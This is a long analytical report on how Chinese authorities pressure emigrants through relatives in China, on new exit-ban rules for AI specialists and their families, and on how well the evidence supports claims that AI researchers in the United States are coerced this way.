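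The officer instead tried to recruit Gu, urging him in calls and text messages to report on democracy activists in the United States. The officer said life would get better for Gu and his relatives in China if he agreed. Gu recorded the conversations and gave them to Radio Free Asia, which published the story. According to Gu, the authorities then harassed his family and froze a property in his name worth more than $300,000.

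The officer first mentioned Gu's relatives as people who stood to benefit, and the family suffered only after Gu had exposed him. Such an offer still contains a threat, since it implies that life will not improve for the relatives of someone who refuses. But Gu had made the officer think he was afraid and wanted to come home, so the episode does not show how often police make such approaches unprompted.

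### Why it is hard to detect and prosecute

Outside China, the only visible sign of this pressure may be a phone call from a parent. The people making the threats are usually in China. Dutch prosecutors looked into 24 reports of harassment and intimidation by Chinese officials or people working for them, and concluded in 2020 that they could not bring charges because the suspects were in China. Joshua Skule, a retired senior FBI official, asked "What U.S. law is broken?" when describing a similar problem in the United States.

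Most of the victims ICIJ interviewed had not reported the threats to the police, because they feared retaliation or did not believe the authorities could help. Several of those who did report them said the police either told them there was no evidence of a crime or never followed up.

American prosecutors can more easily charge someone who helps a foreign government on American soil. Anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction generally has to notify the attorney general, and failing to do so is a crime even without proof of a threat. In May 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted a Chinese American community leader of this offense for his part in an alleged Chinese police station in New York, but acquitted him of a related conspiracy charge. Newsday reported that his lawyer called it a mundane paperwork case and planned to appeal. Lawyers for some academics in China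 Initiative cases had made a similar complaint. The Fox Hunt convictions are better evidence of coercion, because the stalking charges required prosecutors to prove what the men did to the family.

### How often it happens

ICIJ's China Targets investigation, published in 2025, is the largest recent collection of first-hand accounts. Its 104 journalists in 30 countries interviewed 105 people living in 23 countries. Half of the interviewees said officials had questioned or intimidated their families in China or Hong Kong. Sixty believed Chinese officials or their proxies had followed or spied on them, and 22 reported physical threats or assaults by civilian supporters of the Communist Party. According to these accounts, some of the officials came from the MSS and others from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

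ICIJ's *What is the China Targets investigation?* explains that reporters checked the accounts against internal police documents, secret recordings of interrogations, and calls and messages between 11 security officers and nine targets. This makes it very unlikely that the interviewees invented the pattern, though the reporters could not have had recordings for most of these people. The reporters looked for people whom Chinese authorities had already targeted, so the finding that half had families who came under pressure does not give a rate for all Chinese critics abroad, let alone all emigrants.

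Freedom House, an American human rights group, keeps a worldwide count of direct, physical incidents in which governments target people abroad, such as detentions, deportations and assaults. Its report *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by at least 54 governments. China was responsible for 319 of the 1,375, or 23 percent, according to ICIJ's *‘Escalating efforts’*. The count leaves out threats to relatives, which are harder to trace and confirm, so nobody knows how many families come under pressure each year or whether the number is rising.

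For the same reason, the count cannot show which of the 54 governments use relatives. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Vietnam and Russia ranked next after China in 2025, but that ranking is also based on physical incidents. Individual cases show that China is not the only state to use this method. In 2020 Saudi Arabia detained two adult children of Saad al-Jabri, a former intelligence official living in Canada, and the family says the purpose was to force him to return. In 2017 the BBC complained to the United Nations that Iran was persecuting BBC Persian journalists in London and interrogating their relatives in Iran.

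### Beijing's response

China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that transnational repression was a "groundless accusation" and that there was "no such thing" as reaching across borders to target dissidents. The foreign ministry told the Associated Press that Chinese authorities handle cases lawfully and respect other countries' sovereignty, and urged those countries not to become a haven for corrupt officials. Hong Kong's Security Bureau said it was legitimate to pursue people who had fled after breaking national security laws, including by cutting off their money.

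China has a reasonable complaint about fugitives, since some of the people it seeks may well have stolen public funds and it has no extradition treaty with the United States. That would not justify punishing their relatives. The general denial is hard to reconcile with the police captain's remark about the kite, the 2013 training slides and official reports that credit family influence for fugitives' return.

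### Could it work on an engineer?

The known targets are mostly political dissidents, Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kong activists, followers of the banned Falun Gong spiritual movement, and officials or businesspeople accused of crimes. Gu was a chemist and Kong was studying engineering, but the officers in their cases were interested in politics and are not known to have asked about research. H. came under pressure because of what he knew about a politician. None of these cases involved a demand for an employer's technical secrets.

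Much of this method would also work on an engineer. Police can visit parents in Chengdu just as easily whether their child in California writes essays or trains AI models. The MSS, which visited Kong's family, also collects foreign intelligence. The officer in Gu's case went beyond demanding silence and asked for regular reports on other people in the United States.

Forcing someone to steal secrets is harder than forcing them to stay silent. An officer can see whether a critic has stopped speaking or a fugitive has come home. To get technical secrets, the officer has to know what to ask for and be able to judge the answer. A resentful engineer might hand over something useless or go to the FBI. The engineer would also be committing a serious crime, while a student who cancels a speech breaks no law. These difficulties matter less for a research idea that fits in one sentence, because the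 engineer could pass it on without copying any files.

A state can exploit a family without threatening anyone. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security had emailed tracking links to relatives of officials and politicians to learn about their devices and networks. This method would also work on an engineer whose relatives all live in the United States. An analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers target family members to surveil hard targets* said that such targeting of Western political figures' families was relatively rare.

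The lack of public cases involving technical secrets is only weak evidence that there are none. Jiang, Gu and H. all refused, and the first two chose to tell their stories. An engineer who gave in would have good reason to stay silent, to protect the family and avoid prison. ICIJ would probably have missed such a person, because its reporters were looking for critics of the government.

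## What risks do AI specialists and their families face inside China?

China's government limits foreign travel by some of the people who build its AI systems. Since September 2026, it has reportedly also made some of their spouses and children ask permission before going abroad. Most information about these limits comes from anonymous sources, but the government's rules on exit bans, which are orders that stop a person from leaving the country, are public. Some of these rules apply to researchers who live overseas and come back to see their parents.

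### From nuclear scientists to AI engineers

Chinese authorities already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In some cases the restrictions extended to their families, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. These categories left out most leading AI engineers, who work for private companies.

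In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including the technology group Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) also cites a report by the news site The Information that some DeepSeek employees had been asked to surrender their passports.

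The restrictions are older at some private companies. An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company, interviewed anonymously for 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), said he and other staff with access to secrets had faced travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong.

In Bloomberg's second report, on September 28, 2026, sources said that government agencies had begun telling prominent startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies about wider restrictions. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives whose work the government considers critical to national security now needed approval even for a short trip. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a detailed summary in Chinese, adds that this was not a blanket ban, and that it was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of all restricted staff. Two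 of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get their relatives' trips approved, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The government reportedly plans to add more people over time.

The chip executive's account also describes a partial measure. His spouse and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual. Nobody has published how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse requests.

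The requirement affects families even if officials approve every trip. Without it, a founder who wanted to leave China for good could take the family on holiday and not come back, and 吳 mentions speculation that the real aim is to prevent this. If the family stays in China while the founder attends a conference in California, the founder has a strong reason to return. In that limited sense, the requirement already uses relatives to influence someone abroad, though that person works for a Chinese company, not an American one.

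### The exit and entry rules

On July 31, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering the country. It took effect on September 15. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
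|---|---|---|
| The citizen has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| The citizen has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A national ministry, or the government of the citizen's home province once an embassy or other body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the citizen returns to China |
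| The citizen has broken rules such as those on export control or technology trade, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | Not specified |

The third ground matters most to engineers at Chinese AI companies. It applies only to people who have broken a rule, though Prior describes it more broadly, as a power to stop people from leaving if their expertise threatens China's industrial and technological security. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) that officials may not stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese center that advises companies on export controls, reads the regulation more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be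 at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule.

Song and Guan's reading is closer to the wording, but the difference may not protect many people. Since 2013, China's exit and entry law has allowed a national ministry to stop any citizen from leaving if it decides that their departure may endanger national security or interests, even without a violation.

An engineer could also break the technology rules without taking any files abroad. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or a conversation might count as exporting controlled technology, and to conduct a legal review before an employee joins an overseas competitor. An engineer who moves from a Chinese lab to an American one takes the kind of knowledge that such a review is meant to identify.

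The authority that imposes a ban must normally give the person written notice of the facts, the legal basis and how to challenge the decision. It can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Two of the three grounds for a ban concern some form of security, so officials could use the exception often, and a traveler might first learn of a ban at the airport.

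None of this explains the approvals that Bloomberg reported. The articles on exit bans don't mention advance permission for AI staff, and a founder's spouse who teaches piano has not broken any export rule. Song and Guan stress that an employer's internal approval procedure is separate from a formal exit ban, and that border officers enforce only the ban. They were writing about public officials, and an engineer at Alibaba would not normally count as one. The approvals may rest on the broad clause in the older law, or on requests from officials that a private company would not want to refuse.

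China's National Immigration Administration said the regulation would not restrict normal travel, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). This is probably true for most travelers, since much of the regulation concerns safety warnings, visa fraud and the agencies that handle travel documents. But the assurance came two weeks before Bloomberg's report on families, so it does not address that report.

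### Manus and the fear of losing whole teams

The government could keep people from leaving China even before the new regulation existed, as the case of the AI startup Manus showed. Two Chinese nationals founded the company in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American investment restrictions. In December 2025 Meta moved to buy it for about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving the country, according to CISTEC, while Prior reports that they barred both founders. In April China's state planning agency ordered the deal undone on national security grounds. Meta has since begun separating the two companies' operations and data systems.

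Buying a startup is one of the quickest ways to acquire an AI team, because the founders and engineers usually come with it. Bloomberg reported that Meta's purchase of Manus had made Chinese officials more worried about losing technology and talent. The timing is consistent with this, since Bloomberg says the travel limits on private AI staff began in early 2026, soon after the purchase. However, Newtalk notes that there is no evidence the deal directly caused the restrictions on staff and their families. The chip executive had already been under similar limits for years, so the deal more likely sped up a policy that was already spreading.

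Moving the company's headquarters to Singapore did not protect its founders once they were in China. An engineer who has moved to California is similarly unprotected when flying back for a wedding.

The controls may also backfire. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis quoted by Prior, argued that restricting skilled workers would do China more damage than tightening controls on money. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Some may leave before they become important enough to restrict.

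### Researchers who live abroad and visit

A Chinese citizen who works at an American lab could fall under the second ground in Article 4, which concerns conduct abroad. The ban starts when the person returns to China, so it would apply even to someone on a two-week visit. The article does not require a conviction or specify whose law the person must have broken. This ground would be easy to use against a political activist but harder to justify against someone who did ordinary research at an American company, though the third ground might apply if that person had earlier taken controlled technology from a Chinese employer.

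Under Chinese law, someone born in China who has settled abroad and become an American citizen automatically loses Chinese nationality, so Article 4 no longer applies. The person enters China as a foreigner, and a false statement on a visa application can bring an entry ban of one to five years. Under the 2013 law, officials can stop a foreigner from leaving if the person is a suspect or defendant in a criminal case, or on other grounds set out in laws or regulations. CISTEC thinks this could cover foreigners who break China's export rules.

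Border officials can also ask travelers of any nationality for documents and electronic data to verify who they are and why they are traveling. An engineer who brings a work laptop to Beijing therefore takes a risk even if they have no relatives there.

In September 2026 the US State Department advised Americans to "exercise increased caution" in mainland China. According to Prior, it warned that China imposes exit bans without fair or open legal proceedings, and that visitors could be wrongly detained. The warning shows that American officials take the danger seriously, but it does not establish how many visitors have been unable to leave or whether any of them worked in AI.

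### Youlin Chen

The best-documented recent case of an American scientist held after a family visit is that of Youlin Chen, a Boston seismologist whose work involves earthquakes and nuclear tests, not AI. Chen was born in China, moved to the United States in 1998 and became an American citizen in 2011. In November 2024 he visited his parents in Beijing. State security agents detained him at the airport on the 5th as he prepared to fly home.

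Chinese authorities charged Chen with espionage on May 1, 2025. He could face life imprisonment or death, according to Samson's *Boston seismologist's family breaks silence after 2 years of secret detention* (2026). Chen's research had funding from the State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory. One 2020 study used seismic data partly collected in China to examine North Korea's six known nuclear tests. His wife, Yufang Rong, says his work was open and he did nothing wrong. China's foreign ministry denied any "wrongful detention" but did not deny that he was in custody, according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained*.

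The motive is uncertain. Global Reach, a nonprofit that advises Chen's family, called the arrest "likely an effort" to learn how the United States detects nuclear tests from seismic data, according to ABC News' *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China* (2026). If so, officials would have used a visit home to get technical knowledge, which is close to what people fear for AI researchers. But Global Reach is working for Chen's release and did not back its claim with an account of what interrogators had asked him. American diplomats have visited him several times but are not allowed to discuss the case with him. Investigators may instead have objected to his use of data from China, secret or not.

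No published account suggests that officials threatened Chen's parents. His family tie mattered because it brought him to Beijing, whereas in other cases Chinese police pressure relatives to reach someone who stays abroad. A researcher can avoid Chen's risk by not visiting, but that means not seeing elderly parents.

Chen's American citizenship brought him diplomatic help but did not prevent his arrest. Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated him as wrongfully detained in March 2026, and President Trump raised his case with Xi Jinping in May. AsiaOne's *Wife of US seismologist held in China says Trump will ask Xi* (2026) reports that he was still in custody on September 22, when Rong said the White House had assured her that Trump would ask Xi to free him at their summit that week. A Chinese citizen with an American green card would have had no right to visits from American diplomats.

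The US government considered only one other American to be wrongfully detained in China at that point. Min Zin, a scholar of Myanmar politics, had traveled to Kunming for an academic workshop in June 2026, and the authorities held him on suspicion of endangering national security, according to *Wife of detained Chinese American scientist hopes Trump brings up his case* (Tang, 2026). Two detainees are few compared with the number of American academics who visit China, but the count may be incomplete. Chen's detention stayed out of the news for 20 months while his family and the US government hoped that quiet diplomacy would free him, and other families may also be keeping detentions quiet.

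### Keeping talent or gaining leverage

The travel approvals and the third ground in Article 4 are clearly meant to keep technology and the people who understand it in China. The regulation refers to industrial and technological security, and Bloomberg's sources described the approvals in similar terms. Both measures mainly affect people who work in China. No description of the families on the list includes a case like that of an engineer at a California lab whose parents are retired teachers in Chengdu.

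The government may also want these controls for leverage over researchers overseas, but this is an inference. It is plausible because an official who can stop a mother from visiting her daughter in San Francisco can offer to allow the trip in return for the daughter's cooperation. But the controls would look much the same if Beijing cared only about keeping its own engineers, so news that officials had added another Chinese company to the list would be weak evidence that they want leverage overseas.

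Stronger evidence would be a refusal to let someone travel that made no sense as a way to keep talent at home, such as stopping the parents of an American lab's employee when neither had ever worked with sensitive technology. It would be stronger still if someone then offered to lift the restriction in return for information, and the employee had a recording or message to prove it. For visitors, it would help to know whether officials had questioned AI researchers about their American employers' methods before letting them leave. One well-documented case would prove that this can happen, but showing that it is a policy would take several similar cases or an internal instruction.

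## Have relatives been used as leverage against AI researchers in the United States?

No public indictment, court ruling or US agency finding names an AI researcher in the United States whom Chinese officials have pressured through relatives, and no AI researcher in the country is known to have described such pressure under their own name. The claim that this happens comes mainly from two spring 2025 publications: a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, and an investigation by student journalists at Stanford University. Most of their sources are anonymous, and the incidents they describe in any detail involve students, not employees of AI companies.

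### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers how the US government might build and guard an AI system far more capable than people. The Harris brothers interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab researchers and intelligence professionals. In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo reported that the brothers said an unredacted version had circulated inside the White House.

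In four pages on personnel, the brothers write that the MSS routinely uses ethnic Chinese people's family, money and other ties to the mainland to press them for commercial and other intelligence. The same page links to three public documents. The indictment of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, alleges no threat to anyone's relatives. A survey of Chinese espionage by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) does not count coerced cases. The third document is a news article about Xi Jinping's call for ethnic Chinese people to tell Beijing's story. The claim about relatives therefore depends on the interviews.

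Unnamed intelligence professionals with "direct experience countering these activities" told the brothers that the pressure typically begins with small penalties, such as limits on a relative's healthcare or career. They said officials then confiscate property, imprison relatives or make them disappear, and intimidate the target on American soil. Much of this matches what Chinese police have done to the families of fugitives and dissidents, so the professionals may well have been describing real cases. But the brothers don't say how many people told them this, which cases those people had worked on, or whether any target was a scientist. The only document they link to at this point is an opinion article about Chinese police stations in the United States.

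A former senior national security executive told the brothers about a power cut in Oakland that blacked out a Berkeley dormitory and took down most of the campus's internet. According to the executive, the dormitory's resident assistant told counterintelligence staff that the Chinese students were panicking because they had to check in at set times. If a student missed a check-in, the executive said, "maybe your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up", or the student's brother might not be allowed to travel.

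The story passed from the students to the resident assistant, then to counterintelligence staff, then to the executive, who told the Harrises. The executive did not claim to have met the students. The "maybe" suggests that the executive mentioned insulin as an example of what could happen, so it is unclear whether any student brought it up. The executive also called the students "operatives", although people who have to check in may be under surveillance themselves. The published version redacts the executive's workplace and gives no date. With a date, a reporter could look up the power cut and try to find the resident assistant, and the government could search for a written record of the conversation.

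The report's closest evidence about AI companies is a remark by a former senior intelligence official, who described non-public cases in which unpublished Google research reached China and became widely available to university students there. The official could have known this firsthand. But the published remark doesn't include how the research left Google, so hacking, a paid recruit or a careless colleague could explain it just as well as a coerced employee.

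The executive summary states that all American frontier labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. The pages on personnel attribute this judgment to one former defense official with long counterintelligence experience. (He may be the former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, quoted on an earlier page, since both make very similar remarks about how legislators would react if they knew.) The brothers call the judgment his "assessment" and do not say that he had investigated a lab. Even if he is right, hackers alone could have penetrated the labs, so his assessment does not show that anyone's parents received a visit.

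The brothers go further and say Americans should assume China already knows every algorithmic secret the labs hold. This is a planning assumption rather than a finding, though it might be sensible for someone designing a secure building. Lab insiders had told the brothers during their previous investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, but no one had publicly confirmed this by the end of 2025.

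OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated, but Perrigo presents this as a reply to an account of two software vulnerabilities. Greg Allen of CSIS, the outside expert quoted in the article, agreed that the labs were poorly defended, but he was also talking about hacking. Neither addressed the claims about relatives.

### The Stanford investigation

Stanford students Elsa Johnson and Garret Molloy spent almost a year on The Stanford Review's *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*. They interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and China specialists, most of them anonymously, and said they had sought corroboration from public records, further interviews or experts. They used "spying" in the everyday rather than the legal sense, to mean secretly collecting information, so some of the conduct they describe may not be a crime.

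According to the article, many Chinese students answer to "handlers". An anonymous Chinese national at Stanford said so and added that the students "just relay the information they have". This person may have had a handler, but the published quotation is about other people. Another student told the journalists what a professor had said about a Chinese student who eventually admitted to meeting a handler. The professor could confirm or deny that story, but the article does not report that the journalists asked. An anonymous faculty member guessed that Chinese students at Stanford must have handlers if those at Edinburgh University did, as a former student there has claimed.

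The journalists' accounts of how many students were reporting have also varied. In the article, an unnamed expert said that "a select number" of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students were reporting to the party. Johnson later told a podcast from the Center for Human Rights at the Catholic University of America that "a lot of them" had to report on their research or experiences. She added that more people had come forward since publication, which may explain the change, but she gave no number.

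Claims about scholarship rules are easier to check than claims about handlers because students sign written agreements. The China Scholarship Council funds an estimated 15 percent of Chinese students at American universities. Experts speaking anonymously told The Stanford Review that recipients must regularly send "Situation Reports" about their research to Chinese diplomatic missions, and that the party uses these to identify and acquire sensitive technology. The article also cites a 2020 report by CSET, which had access to translated agreements and found that students must follow state-defined objectives when applying for research positions. Radio Free Asia had already reported that recipients sign loyalty pledges backed by guarantors, often relatives, who face financial penalties if the student breaks the pledge.

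A guarantor clause puts relatives at risk, in writing, for what a student does in the United States. But a debt is a much milder threat than detention, and the article does not report that anyone has enforced such a debt to obtain research. Progress reports are a normal condition of a scholarship, and become a problem when they contain a laboratory's unpublished results or results controlled by export law. The article does not reproduce a Situation Report, so readers cannot tell whether one resembles a student's summary of the year or an intelligence report. The article also does not establish that these duties continue after a student graduates and joins an AI company.

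The strongest testimony in the article comes from Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, who spoke under his own name. Turpin said Chinese authorities had brought in parents and relatives "for a talk with the police" to encourage people to turn over information. He described a system of rewards and punishments, and said it was relatively easy for the government to reach a student with access to something it wanted. Turpin's account deserves more weight than the handler stories because someone in that job could have read intelligence on real cases. But his quotes are about students and include no names, dates or fields of research. The journalists write that people who refuse face "the most harrowing of punishments on their families", which is stronger than anything they quote Turpin as saying.

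Larry Diamond, a Stanford professor who also spoke on the record, described students who had praised the Dalai Lama or criticized China's government and then heard that their families could get in trouble. He did not name the students. This was pressure through relatives on an American campus, but it was meant to control what students said, not to obtain research.

The article then cites the case of Chen Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, as an example of coercion. In 2020 prosecutors charged Song with concealing military ties to get a visa, and alleged that she had sent updates on her research to a Chinese government body. The parts of the charges that the article quotes don't mention her relatives or a threat, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2021.

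According to one of the article's own experts, some students hand over as little as they can, some comply to keep their scholarships, and others cooperate fully to get ahead. If that is right, many of those who comply are not acting mainly out of fear for their parents.

### Testimony in Congress

Johnson testified about her own experience before the House education committee on March 26, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her* (2026), she told the committee that a man calling himself Charles Chen had contacted her on Instagram in her first year. She said the FBI had warned her privately that China was watching her and her family. The FBI has not commented publicly on the specifics.

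The 2025 article opened with Chen's messages to a student it called Anna, whom he offered to fly to Beijing. Experts who helped her thought he was probably working for the MSS. Anna may be Johnson, in which case the article and the testimony describe the same case. Chen relied on friendliness and free travel, and mostly targeted women who studied China. Watching an American student's family is alarming, but it differs from threatening to punish them unless she hands over research.

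On the podcast, Johnson mentioned Chinese students who had criticized the party in class and whose parents were in a police station the next day, but she gave no names or documents. The College Fix's *Reports of Chinese espionage at Stanford prompt freedom concerns* recounts a talk that Johnson and Molloy gave at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, where Johnson said of Stanford's Chinese students, "They're afraid for their families." That fear is plausible given what has happened to the families of critics, but students would have it even if officials had never asked any of them for research.

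At the hearing in March, the Oregon Democrat Bonamici accepted that foreign espionage might exist on campuses but said "we can't easily quantify" whether it affected student life (*Ranking Member Bonamici Delivers Opening Statement on Rising Costs of Higher Education*). She also worried that the discussion would turn to "xenophobic conspiracy theories". Her point about numbers is hard to dispute, since even the journalists' sources gave no count of coerced students.

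### Coercion among known spies

Past cases give some idea of how often coercion leads to espionage. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research office, keeps a database of Americans who have spied or committed related offenses. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) analyzed 209 of them. Researchers coded each person's motives from public sources and chose one as the main motive. The table gives numbers of people.

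| Began offending | People | Had foreign relatives | Mainly money | Mainly divided loyalties | Mainly coercion | Coercion played any part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 36 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 18 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 31 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 2 |

Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. It played some part for 11. In the most recent group, almost half had foreign relatives, yet coercion was nobody's main motive. Divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, motivated 30 people in that group to some degree, and 13 of them were born in the United States.

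Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. Soviet-bloc services could no longer threaten people in the West through relatives trapped in Eastern Europe after the Iron Curtain fell, and blackmail over homosexuality became much less effective as American attitudes changed. The first reason does not apply to China, where officials can still detain relatives or stop them from leaving, so the low numbers since 1980 may be a poor guide to what China could do now.

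They also leave out the people most exposed to this kind of pressure, because the database covers only American citizens. Herbig mentions a Chinese intelligence officer in one spy ring who is missing from it for that reason. A Chinese citizen working at a California lab would be missing too. When an earlier edition came out, Herbig told The Washington Times (2008) that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to determine real trends.

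Classifying spies' motives is also subjective, as Herbig acknowledges, and spies tend to describe their actions favorably after they are caught. That tendency probably makes the low figure for coercion more convincing, because a defendant who had acted under threat would usually gain sympathy by saying so. The exception is a defendant who kept quiet because they still feared for their relatives.

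The CSIS survey covers the United States but has less information on motive. It lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the country since 2000. Nearly half involved hacking, which requires no recruit. When China recruited agents in the traditional way, it usually offered sex or money, according to the survey. CSIS also describes Chinese nationals in the United States as "more susceptible to coercion" because they often plan to go home or have close family in China. This is a judgment about vulnerability, and CSIS does not report how many of the 224 instances involved a threat to relatives. It calls the list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

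On the role of ethnicity, the survey seems to conflict with the Gladstone report that links to it. Several former defense and intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that the MSS prioritizes ethnicity over nationality when choosing targets. CSIS finds that nationality helps to predict espionage but ethnicity does not, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. Both could be true if the MSS approaches many Chinese Americans and nearly all of them refuse. CSIS publishes no figures for this comparison, and the officers are anonymous, so both claims are hard to test.

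### How much the silence proves

A researcher might stay quiet for fear of retaliation, as many dissidents do, and also for fear that telling an employer would end their career, even if they had refused to hand anything over. The government also has reason to stay quiet, because publicizing a case could expose how it found out. Stanford insiders told The Stanford Review that espionage cases on campus become public only in extraordinary circumstances, and that the usual response is to cancel a visa without announcing it. If so, the number of publicly known cases at Stanford is a poor guide to how many there have been.

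How much can be inferred from the lack of a public case depends on how willing victims are to talk. Suppose that Chinese officials had pressured ten AI researchers through their families, and that each researcher independently had a 5 percent chance of going public. The chance that none of them would have gone public is about 60 percent. With a hundred researchers, it falls to less than 1 percent, but if each had only a 1 percent chance of going public, it would be about 37 percent. Nobody knows how likely a victim is to go public. The lack of a public case is therefore almost no evidence about whether a handful of researchers have faced this pressure. It is somewhat stronger evidence against a campaign involving hundreds, especially since dozens of dissidents have described what happened to their own families.

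Anonymous accounts don't fill the gap, because readers can't check how a source knows something, whether two sources heard the same rumor, or what was left out. Sources may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but the Gladstone and Stanford publications could be drawing on many independent cases or on a few stories that circulate among the same former officials. Secrecy also makes the claim hard to disprove, and impossible if a lack of prosecutions is treated as a sign that the government hides its cases well.

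The matter could be settled without naming a victim. A court could hear evidence given under a pseudonym, as one did in the Brooklyn Fox Hunt trial, or the FBI could publish the number of AI employees who had reported threats to relatives. Even a statement from one lab's security team that it had seen messages or recordings from such a case would be better evidence than either publication contains.

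### Objections from Asian American groups

Asian American organizations mainly object to treating everyone with similar origins as suspect because some may face pressure. The House committee on competition with China held a hearing on economic espionage in June 2026. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign combining hacking, human intelligence, academic collaboration and investment. John Yang, head of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, told the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer".

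The group's summary of Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang For Hearing of the Select Committee*, does not deny the threat is real, but it calls for precise, evidence-based enforcement and rejects policies that conflate Asian Americans and immigrants with foreign governments. The Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF, 2026) reported that one witness at the hearing had called for stripping 1.5 million Chinese Americans of their citizenship. Its director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, said that overly broad investigations drive talent away "without making us any safer".

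The Stanford Review dismisses such objections. It says AASF and the state newspaper China Daily "can hardly be distinguished" when they condemn espionage investigations, and quotes Michelle Steel, an Asian American member of Congress, who called claims of racial profiling a deliberate effort to hide Beijing's mistreatment of its citizens. But China Daily making the same criticism does not make it wrong, and the failed prosecutions of Anming Hu and Gang Chen gave Asian American scientists their own grounds for concern.

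The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Johnson says Chinese students are victims of their government, and the article says ethnicity should not be a basis for investigation. The Harrises also call Chinese researchers "invaluable" to American technology. They disagree with groups such as AASF about how far to act on a danger when the public evidence involving AI researchers is still secondhand. Broad suspicion could make firsthand evidence harder to get. An engineer whose parents in China were visited by the police is less likely to tell a lab's security team if the team already treats employees with parents there as suspect.

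## How much of the US AI workforce was educated in China, and how many leave?

Roughly 35 to 42 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, depending on the count. Few of them seem to leave. One study followed 100 such researchers from 2019 to 2025, and ten went to China. Both figures describe people who publish papers, and no frontier lab is known to have released a similar count of its own staff.

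### Counting conference authors

Most of the statistics come from a method devised by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute until MacroPolo closed in 2025. MacroPolo took authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and looked up where they had studied and where they worked. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from.

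Classifying researchers by where they took their first degree works better for some people than for others. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) mentions Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong, worked at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing, and is now at MIT and Google DeepMind. He would count as Chinese. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, would count as American.

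MacroPolo's first study sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Its second, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered the 2022 conference and found that the share of authors with a first degree from China had risen from 29 to 47 percent. Among authors at US institutions, the share was 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. This may be the source of the 38 percent that Just Security cites.

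Two newer counts use the 2025 conference. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) continues MacroPolo's series and covers more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The table shows both counts alongside the earlier results, some of which come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

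| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% | 32% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 41% | 37% |
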